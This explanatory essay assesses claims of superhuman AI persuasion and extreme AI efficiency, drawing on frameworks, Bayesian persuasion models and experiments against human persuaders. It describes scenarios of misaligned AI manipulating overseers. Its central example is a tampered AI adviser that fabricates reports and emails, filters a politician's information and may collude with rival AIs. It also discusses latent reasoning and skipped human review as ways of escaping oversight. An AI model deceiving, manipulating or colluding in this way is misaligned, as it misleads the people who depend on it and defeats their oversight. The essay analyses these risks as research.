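# Superhuman persuasion and extreme efficiency in AI: how plausible they are and how to assess the claims

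## What the claims say and the terms needed to judge them

Two claims recur in discussions of advanced AI. The first is that AI systems will persuade people far better than any human can. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he expects AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", a remark that *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) lists among its references. The second is that AI systems will work vastly faster or more cheaply once they stop doing things in ways that suit humans, such as reasoning in readable sentences or waiting for a person to check each result.

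Both claims are mostly about large language models, which are AI systems trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Chatbots run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as searching the web or running code. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a test of an old frontier model may understate what a current one can do.

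Each claim can also be read in several ways, some much stronger than others. "Superhuman" persuasion can mean slightly better than a typical person or irresistible, and "ten times more efficient" can refer to hours, electricity or money.

### A ladder of persuasion claims

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. The claims about AI's ability to do this form a ladder:

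1. **Better than an average person.** AI moves people more than untrained people do in the same setting.
2. **Better than experts.** AI moves people more, on average, than skilled human persuaders do in the same setting. The short name for this is expert-surpassing persuasion.
3. **Better than experts who have AI help.** The advantage survives when the experts can learn from the AI or use it.
4. **Near-irresistible.** AI can bring almost anyone to almost any belief or act.

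Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with each of the human standards on this ladder and reported the result in their title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included ordinary members of an online survey panel, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

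That AI help was limited, because the debaters still had to write every message themselves and the platform blocked copying and pasting. An expert who could consult a model during the conversation would be a harder opponent, though the contest would then be partly AI against AI.

Near-irresistible persuasion is an absolute power over the listener, whereas the other claims compare AI with people. A persuader could have twice the effect of the best human and still barely change most listeners' views. So no number of wins over human persuaders would show that an AI is nearly irresistible, and an AI that fails to talk someone into a ruinous act may still beat every expert at shifting opinions on tax.

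Published definitions of "superhuman" persuasion range from weak to very strong. AI News reported that OpenAI ranked a model's arguments against human replies from the forum Reddit and reserved "superhuman" for the 95th percentile or higher, which one human reply in twenty reaches by definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out how the company would track dangerous capabilities, used the word for something much stronger. Its "Low" level meant content as persuasive as a low-quality article, and "Medium" meant content as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. "High" matched a "country-wide change agent". "Critical", the level it described as superhuman, meant content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme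 that is stronger in one respect, because the AI must reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation.

*Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post, goes beyond these to "arbitrary behavioural control", in which sounds or words make a body do anything it physically can. Its author would be surprised by persuasion above the level of a charismatic leader who can tailor the message to very many people at once.

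### Persuasion and its neighbours

Whether a case counts as persuasion depends on how the influence works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. Coercion uses "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of injury. Exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Influence that nobody could resist would not count as persuasion on this definition, which is a reason to speak of "near-irresistible" persuasion.

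Within persuasion, they separate rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs, but someone can also manipulate by playing on a real fear without saying anything false. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

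Bribery needs separate treatment because some people count it, along with blackmail, as "superpersuasion". *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that much human persuasion is an exchange in which people get something they want. But if payment counts, any AI system with a large bank account is a powerful persuader, whatever its skill with words. An AI that pays a stranger to carry out a task has shown that it can spend money, which may well be dangerous but is not evidence of how well it persuades through conversation.

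Intent raises a similar difficulty. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended the change. On that definition, a chatbot that leaves its user with a mistaken idea has persuaded them. So has an AI adviser that people believe because its advice is usually good. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers this case more realistic than the usual picture of a persuasive AI as a salesman. An experiment in which a stranger argues for a set position does not measure this kind of trust.

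Measuring people's beliefs or behaviour before and after an exchange with an AI is enough to show that it persuades, but showing that it manipulates also requires examining what it wrote. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, therefore take two measurements. "Propensity" is how often a model uses manipulative cues, measured once when it is instructed to use them and again when it has a hidden goal but no such instruction. "Efficacy" is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. They call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy because a participant may have changed their mind in response to a good argument. The two measurements also track different harms. On their account, manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to get around the person's reasoning, whereas a harmful outcome requires that it succeed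 and leave the person worse off.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence about AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments with a common design. Suppose 300 people rate the statement "the city should make its buses free" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), and the average is 50. A computer then randomly assigns 100 people to each of three groups. The first group talks with a human who argues for free buses, the second talks with an AI that does the same, and the third talks about gardening with a chatbot. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

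| Group (invented data) | Average before | Average after | Effect relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat (active control) | 50 | 52 | n/a |
| Human persuader | 50 | 56 | 4 points |
| AI persuader | 50 | 60 | 8 points |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the conversations or from chance. The gardening group is the active control, a comparison group that has the same kind of conversation on a neutral topic. Its average rose by 2 points although nobody argued for anything, perhaps because people reconsider when asked the same question twice. Subtracting its final average of 52 from the other two groups' final averages gives the percentage-point effects.

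The same data support two accurate headlines, that the AI is "twice as persuasive" as the human and that it beats the human by 4 points on a 100-point scale. The AI's effect of 8 points is far below the 48 points it would show here if it brought everyone to full agreement. The effect is also an average, which could come from everyone moving by 8 points or from ten people in a hundred moving by 80 while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

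With 100 people in a group, a gap of 4 points could plausibly be luck. Real studies are larger (Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations) and report a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. The method used to calculate this interval gives a range that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

The choice of control group matters as much as the size of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat as the control, so their effects measure everything a persuasive conversation adds to a neutral one. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so the difference measures what talking with the model adds to reading a one-sided case. The same model could show a large effect against the neutral chat and a small one against the cards.

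What people rate, and when, also matters. Burtell and Woodside cite an old distinction in persuasion research between an opinion, which is the answer someone gives to a question, and an attitude, which is their inclination to approach or avoid something. A rating taken straight after a chat measures the opinion. Researchers need a later survey to find out whether it lasts, and a task with something at stake to find out whether it guides behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point there is one penny per person.

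### What "efficient" can mean

Efficiency is output per unit of a named resource. Claims about AI involve at least six resources, and improving efficiency for one can leave efficiency for the others unchanged or reduce it.

Speed is elapsed time, often called wall-clock time. Computation is the number of operations the hardware performs. If a company splits a job of 100 machine-hours across 100 machines, it gets the answer in one hour instead of 100, with the same computation and roughly the same energy. Better chips use less energy per operation, even if the model stays the same. Training data is the number of examples a model needs to learn a skill, and developers can sometimes reduce it by using more computation. Money is the least informative of the six measures, because the price a customer pays also reflects subsidies and profit margins. Organisational overhead is the hours people put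 into meetings, handovers and approvals. A better model does not reduce these hours unless the organisation also changes how it works.

OpenAI's thresholds measure gains in different resources. In its 2023 framework, a model reached "Medium" risk in cybersecurity if it saved operators more than half their time on key tasks, while the example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that finds and confirms a twofold gain in computational efficiency. Both gains are roughly twofold, but one is in labour and the other in hardware use, with no rate for converting between them.

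The strong version of the efficiency claim is about human constraints, which are features of how work is done that exist because humans do, read or check the work.

| Human constraint | What it requires | What dropping it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Readable language | Reasoning appears in words | Latent reasoning, which a model carries in internal numbers and does not write out |
| Human examples | The model learns from what people wrote or did | The model learns from its own trials, for instance by playing against itself |
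| Human interfaces | Work passes through screens, forms and documents that suit people | Programs exchange data directly |
| Human review | A person approves the work before it proceeds | Automatic checks, or none |
| Human pace | Output arrives at a speed people can match or follow | Instant replies of any length, at any hour |
| Rules of conduct | The system keeps to the law, to honesty and to its permissions | It takes whatever route is quickest |

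Both claims involve a comparison with human pace. A persuader's throughput is how much text it delivers in a given time, and researchers can restrict it. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one version of their AI with replies of about 51 words and delays of about 92 seconds, to match their human debaters.

Not every entry in the table is waste. Human review takes hours but also catches errors, so a fair measure of the saving from skipping it would subtract the losses caused by errors that get through. Human examples don't obviously slow anyone down. They may limit what a model learns, or they may be the most efficient way to teach it what people want. Breaking rules of conduct often shifts a burden onto someone else, as fraud does, and it is a stretch to call that efficiency.

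### One-off gains and rising rates

Claims can also be ambiguous about how gains change over time. If a research group's output doubles when it adopts a new tool and then stays at the new level, that is a one-off gain. If output doubles every twelve months, growth is fast but its percentage rate is constant. In a third case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes twelve months, the next six and the next three. No physical process could continue this way indefinitely, because it would have to fit infinitely many doublings into 24 months, but even a few steps would look very different from steady growth.

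People call the last pattern an intelligence explosion. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI defined the term as a runaway cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes more capable of further improvements. OpenAI also noted that a model could speed up research without starting such a cycle, because the improvements might be bounded.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a definition that is easier to check. It counts a model as "recursively self improving" if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also last for several months, so a single fast month would not count. Research that ran steadily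 at five times its 2024 speed would meet the definition even if it never sped up further.

### Why the extreme claims matter for catastrophic risk

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Near-irresistible persuasion could lead to harm on that scale because most safeguards on AI involve people, who can open doors, hand over passwords or approve a release. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* says that any interaction with such a system would be dangerous by default, and that a company using one internally would need extreme limits on the flow of information. But *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even a slight edge over humans could be enough to make a system dangerous. The worry about efficiency is that oversight would fall behind. If AI research sped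 up several times over, new capabilities could arrive faster than people could test them, and dropping readable reasoning or human review would make them harder to notice.

Developers have not agreed on whether persuasion belongs among these risks. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which include harm that is immediate or beyond remedy. It said it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse instead. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework divided safety experts and that some critics singled out this removal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's earlier description of the Critical level. Much of this disagreement disappears once different degrees of persuasive power are considered separately. A shift of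 a few points in views on public policy is hard to describe as an immediate and irreversible catastrophe, but the power to make almost anyone act against their own interest clearly could lead to one.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks that September. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, alongside those for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

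## Arguments about how persuasive a machine could become

Experiments can test only existing AI systems. To judge what later systems might do, people rely on arguments about how much more persuasive than the best humans a system could be, and about how much any persuader can influence a listener.

### Room above the best humans

The simplest argument is that some humans are far more persuasive than average, so the average can't be the limit. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-3 (a language model OpenAI released in 2020), treats the most charismatic humans as a lower bound on what is possible, given plenty of time with the target and information about them. It suggests measuring this by how well the best politicians do when they canvass in person and how much people's views change under a spouse's influence.

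Famous demagogues are weaker evidence than they seem of how persuasive a speaker can be. Choosing them in hindsight also selects for people who happened to find a receptive audience, and it is hard to name one who repeated their success in a different country or decade. Spouses and canvassers make a better test, because researchers can measure their influence across many ordinary cases.

A machine might also combine strengths that no single human has all of. Suppose ten expert persuaders each have a style that suits a different tenth of the population. Each expert moves that tenth by 20 points on a 100-point scale and everyone else by 4, for an average of 5.6. A system that had all ten styles and chose the right one for each listener would average 20. That is more than three times any expert's average, even though one of the experts could have moved each listener just as far.

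That calculation assumes that the system can tell which style suits each person, and that a style works no matter who uses it. Part of a veteran's or an old friend's influence comes from who they are, and a machine doesn't acquire their past by copying their words. Some strengths also can't be combined, since nobody can be both a blunt outsider and a loyal insider in the same conversation.

Practice is another possible advantage. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to talk with an AI and report their opinions, enough for about 30 million ten-minute conversations. A person who had ten of these conversations a day would need more than 8,000 years to match that. But a system that learned from answers given straight after a chat might only learn to get polite agreement, and relying on follow-up surveys would make feedback slower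 and scarcer.

Testing messages on simulated listeners would cost even less. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used language models as both persuaders and listeners. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shifted the opinions of every listener model, but by very different amounts. Because its success varied so much between simulated listeners, a message that works in simulation may well fail on a person.

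A machine might also persuade people better by knowing more about them. A man might oppose a new bus lane because he fears it will hurt his sister's shop, and a persuader who knows this can talk about the shop instead of traffic statistics. Experiments so far have found only a small effect from personalisation, but they gave the persuader only a few facts about a stranger, much less than an assistant could learn over years of daily use.

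### The adviser who is usually right

Years of use would also build trust, and a trusted persuader needs less skill. The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this argument about AI systems that outperform people at every task a remote worker can do. It assumes that these systems are trying to make people believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with their training, and that nobody has taken precautions.

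Its main example is a busy politician whose AI tries to turn them against a longtime human adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later had to pay $40 million for emergency repairs. The politician has listened to the AI since then. Over a month, the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents email about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

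A good record can make a surprising claim believable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the politician thinks that 5% of advisers are disloyal, and that the AI would raise the alarm about 99% of the disloyal ones and 1% of the loyal ones. Among 10,000 advisers, the AI would flag 495 of the 500 who are disloyal and 95 of the 9,500 who are loyal. An alarm should therefore raise the politician's estimate that an adviser is disloyal from 5% to 495/590, or about 84%. This reasoning is sound except for the 1% false-alarm rate, which the politician learned from cases where the AI had no reason to lie.

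The same record would not persuade the politician that 1 + 1 = 3, because the politician gives that claim practically no chance to begin with. The post predicts that such an AI would get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a trusted adviser, but it too excludes getting them to accept false arithmetic, which it says an AI probably wouldn't need to do.

The post answers three objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly, but the post argues that they are already adopting it. In January 2026 the US Defense Secretary announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Many political staffers also use AI to summarise bills.

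Others object that people resist beliefs they have a motive to reject. The post replies that most motives would favour believing the AI, since it has a good record, colleagues rely on it, and it can present any of its goals as good for the politician's re-election. A habit of checking claims would be the hardest for the AI to exploit, but the post predicts that few officials would check much.

An AI that filters the politician's information can block a correction that would expose the lie, and one that gets through is a single argument against many. Rival AI systems might catch each other's lies, but they might also collude, or never be in a position to notice. Even if two of them argued in front of the politician, the politician might attribute their disagreement to an ordinary error. The post predicts that people who stopped trusting AI altogether would lose out to those who still trusted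 it.

A commenter pointed out that politicians already rely on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field. He said these advisers have influence, but he wouldn't call them "extremely persuasive", and they haven't been deadly to democracies. The post's author replied that an AI would also control much of what the politician sees and could reach many decision-makers at once, whereas a politician with a human adviser still does most of the thinking. The commenter accepted that the temptation to defer to such a capable system would be strong, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

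He is right that the argument depends on the AI's position and hardly at all on its skill with words. A human with the same record and the same control of the mail might do nearly as well, so the argument gives no reason to think that AI beats experts in the same setting. But it does suggest that an AI with ordinary rhetorical skill could greatly influence someone who depends on it.

### Why listeners are hard to move

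One argument that machines could reach only a low limit of persuasiveness is that people are hard to persuade. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for checking what they hear, because they depend heavily on communication and run a high risk of being misled. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in the group, has developed this into a general argument that people are not gullible. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviews evidence that people compare a message with what they already believe, match their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and examine the arguments. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, summarised his view as that people are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence". He thinks preachers, politicians and advertisers almost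 never produce big changes in public opinion.

The underlying reasoning is that people would have evolved to stop listening to others if listening had usually harmed them. But this kind of selection protects people from harmful beliefs more than from false ones. A voter can be completely wrong about a distant war and never suffer for it. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are vigilant, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

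Vigilance may also work less well on a new kind of speaker. Mercier himself considers an "adaptive lag", in which people's old defences fail against techniques their ancestors never met. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them traits that evade these defences. For example, a person usually needs years of study to give a fluent and detailed answer, so fluency is some evidence of competence, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. This is still a hypothesis, and people could learn to discount fluency as they learned to discount advertising. The larger weakness is that vigilant people are supposed to trust sources that have proved competent and well-meaning, which is how the politician's AI gets its influence.

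People also discount speakers who have something to gain. This defense works well against a salesman but badly against an AI assistant whose motives nobody knows. Rival persuaders can also offset each other's influence, provided that both sides reach the same listener. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a future in which people fear manipulation by other groups' AI, so they stick to sources that share their ideology and don't hear the other side.

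People's interests are harder to change than their opinions, and people scrutinize a belief more closely when holding it would lose them their job than when it would have no consequences for them. But a persuader can change what people believe will serve their interests without changing the interests themselves. Scarce attention is a practical limit on any message that has to compete for notice, but a weaker one on an assistant that people choose to consult or that decides what else they read.

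### A limit for a fully rational listener

None of these considerations is quantitative. Economists have a quantitative model of persuasion, but it assumes a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand how it was produced.

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. She and the prosecutor both initially think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot lie or hide results, but he can design the investigation, for instance by choosing the forensic tests and the questions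 for an expert witness.

The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

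He cannot do better than 60%, because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to where they started. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Let *c* be the share of cases that end in conviction. In those cases her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and in the rest it is at least 0. So:

0.3 = average belief ≥ (*c* × 0.5) + ((1 − *c*) × 0)

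which gives *c* ≤ 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In general, the highest possible share is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for action, up to a maximum of 100%.

| Starting belief | Belief needed to act | Highest possible share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | about 1% |

The lower rows count against near-irresistible persuasion. If a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that a drastic act is wise, and would need to be 90% sure before doing it, even a perfect persuader succeeds only about one time in ninety. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the limit depends only on the listener's initial belief and how sure they need to be before acting.

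A real persuader need not commit to revealing his methods in advance, and *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes the need for this commitment as a limitation of earlier attempts to apply the model to conversations between language models. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader who can lie or keep silent gains no more than one who makes the commitment, as long as the listener is still rational and understands his strategy.

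In the courtroom example, persuasion doesn't make the judge worse off. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

### Breaking the assumptions

An AI could exceed the 60% limit if the judge misunderstood how the evidence was produced. Suppose she believes the test flags only three in seven innocent defendants, but the prosecutor actually reports "guilty" every time. She would then convict all 100 defendants. She might eventually notice that every report says "guilty", but someone who makes a single big decision has no other cases to compare it with.

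The lie works only if the judge doesn't suspect it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official body whose readers can't tell whether a leader has influenced its report. In the courtroom example, this means the judge knows how often the prosecutor can replace the real test result with "guilty". If he can do so in up to three sevenths of cases (about 43%), he can compensate by choosing a test that clears more innocent people, and can still win convictions in 60% of cases, but no more. If he can do so more often than that, a "guilty" report is too weak for the judge to act on, and he wins no convictions.

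Someone who controls several sources can mislead people as a lie would, even if each report is accurate. A flag from the prosecutor's test raises the judge's belief from 30% to 50%. If a second, independent test of the same kind also flagged the defendant, her belief should rise to 70%, and after a third to about 84%. But if the second and third reports merely repeat the first, her belief should stay at 50%. A judge who demanded 80% certainty should convict in at most 37.5% of cases, yet three copies of one report would lead her to convict in 60% if she took them for independent tests. The politician in the adviser example faces the same problem, with a report and many emails that all come from one AI.

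Real listeners also lack the judge's unlimited capacity for thought. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) studies a persuader who chooses which true facts to reveal to a listener who takes them at face value, without asking why the persuader chose them. He argues that finding a convincing selection is computationally very hard, because each new fact can change what all the others suggest, while accepting a selection that someone else supplies is easy. This would explain how people can persuade each other even when all the information is public. In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) found an error in the proof, which dealt with a persuader who must make the listener completely certain. That case is easy if the facts are all true, because the persuader can reveal everything and no further true fact can undo certainty. Grastien gives a new proof that the general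 problem is hard.

A machine that searches more combinations of facts than a person can will find selections that the person would never have thought to check. But the hardness result concerns the worst cases, which the machine couldn't solve either, and plenty of real cherry-picking is easy for anybody.

Wording can matter separately from evidence. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds "framing" to the model, meaning a message that shifts belief without necessarily following the rules of probability. If a well-chosen description of the case raised the judge's starting belief from 30% to 40%, the limit would rise from 60% to 80%.

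The limit also depends on the listener's starting belief, which may be mistaken. If 60 of the 100 defendants were guilty, the same test would flag all 60 and about 17 of the other 40, leading to about 77 convictions. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion between people who start out disagreeing. In one of their examples, a politician gains nothing by designing an experiment for a bureaucrat who shares her starting beliefs, but she can gain if their beliefs differ. So a well-informed AI could exceed the limit honestly, by telling people true things they had underrated.

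People can also be harder to persuade than the model predicts. Robertson's judge is more averse to convicting the innocent than to acquitting the guilty. With his payoffs, she must be more than two-thirds sure of guilt to convict, which lowers the prosecutor's maximum conviction rate to below 45%. A listener who can look things up is also harder to persuade, because the prosecutor's best test in the model leaves the judge exactly 50% sure, and any further evidence of innocence would lead her to acquit. Some people resist persuasion by refusing to update at all, though this is irrational.

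Outside the courtroom, it is often unclear what numbers to use. An economist applied the model to persuasive AI in a forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, and one objection in the discussion there was that in most real situations nobody could list the possible states of the world. The formula is therefore more useful for finding what a claim of extreme persuasion must assume than for predicting how many people an AI will persuade.

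### How far argument alone can go

If these arguments are right, it would not be surprising for a machine to persuade better than human experts. Neither listeners' vigilance nor the Bayesian limit caps persuasion at the level of the best human, and a system could outperform any single expert just by choosing well among existing human styles. The size of the advantage depends on whether experts are held back by their own weaknesses or by listeners' resistance, which only measurement can determine. Experiments have since linked AI's advantage to how many fact-checkable claims it fits into a conversation, a more mundane factor than most of those considered in these arguments.

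The arguments apply less to experts who have AI help. Such experts could use the machine's facts, its range of styles and its knowledge of the listener, so the machine's remaining advantages would be speed, patience and the ability to talk to millions of people at once.

These arguments give no good reason to expect near-irresistible persuasion. The adviser argument comes closest, but it goes only as far as "slightly crazy". *Risks from AI persuasion* considered a feat well short of irresistible, in which people talk with an AI they know may be lying to them, and about half come away trusting it more than any other source for the next few days. The essay gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, and called its estimates "very made-up". For an AI to persuade almost anyone to do almost anything, nearly everybody would have to misjudge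 their sources at the same time and have nobody else they trusted enough to ask.

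## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Until mid-2025, most experiments compared AI with people who had no special skill at persuasion, and on average they found little difference. Researchers have since tested newer models against paid and practised experts and found the AI clearly more persuasive.

### Contests with ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about that person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

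When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved towards its side were 81% higher than when they debated an ordinary person who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If GPT-4 and a human did not have equal effects, GPT-4 had the larger one about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were only 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it, and many readers took this result as evidence that AI can exploit such data. Salvi and colleagues withdrew the finding in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal data still beat ordinary people, but the experiment doesn't show that the data was the reason.

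The human debaters earned a flat fee, so they had little reason to try hard. To address this, Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for success in an experiment first reported in 2025 and described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-option questions, while the human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, argued for it, and 59.9% of the time when a human did.

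The right baseline for these figures is about 50%. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, so without any persuasion they would have picked an assigned right answer 70% of the time and an assigned wrong one 30% of the time, or about 50% on average. Claude added about 17.5 points to that baseline and the humans about 10. Claude was also more effective at misleading people, who got 55% of the answers right when it tried to mislead them, compared with 62% when a human did.

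Claude's lead started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had once stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6%). This is the vigilance that Mercier describes, and it took only a few minutes to develop. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

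A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly beat the humans overall, although it was better than them at misleading people. The humans were also a fairly weak standard despite the money, since they wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including early versions of both experiments above. Its measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between the average scores for AI and humans, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The combined estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *g* of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point.

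The studies behind that average disagree, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between their results reflects real differences rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used the older models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A statistical model that included the type of AI, the format and the topic accounted for most of the variation, but it fitted five terms to only 12 results, so it might have done this even if none of those factors mattered. The conclusion that AI is about as persuasive as people fairly summarizes these studies, but it is a poor guide to later models because the search for studies ended in May 2025.

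An early debating test also came out close to even. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Independent raters chose the winners, so the result measures the quality of the debating, not whether anyone changed their mind.

### Four kinds of human opponent

The most demanding test so far is a set of four studies that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. Three studies measured opinions on ten UK policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

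The opinion studies compared people's ratings of a proposal before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in a 2025 study by some of the same researchers.

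The human side had four groups, with very different backgrounds and terms:

| Human group | Selection | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | UK-representative sample of an online panel | £12 an hour; £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top 10% or so of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; about 13 tournament conversations |
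| Elite debaters (56) | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |

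The selected laypeople came from a tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of listeners over three weeks and four rounds. The researchers promoted those who shifted opinions most. The debaters had one advantage, because they voted on which policy positions would be easiest to argue for, and every other group had to use the same ones. Payment per conversation rose with a persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so the debaters and selected laypeople had a direct incentive to try to match it.

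AI beat all four groups:

| Human group | Humans' effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

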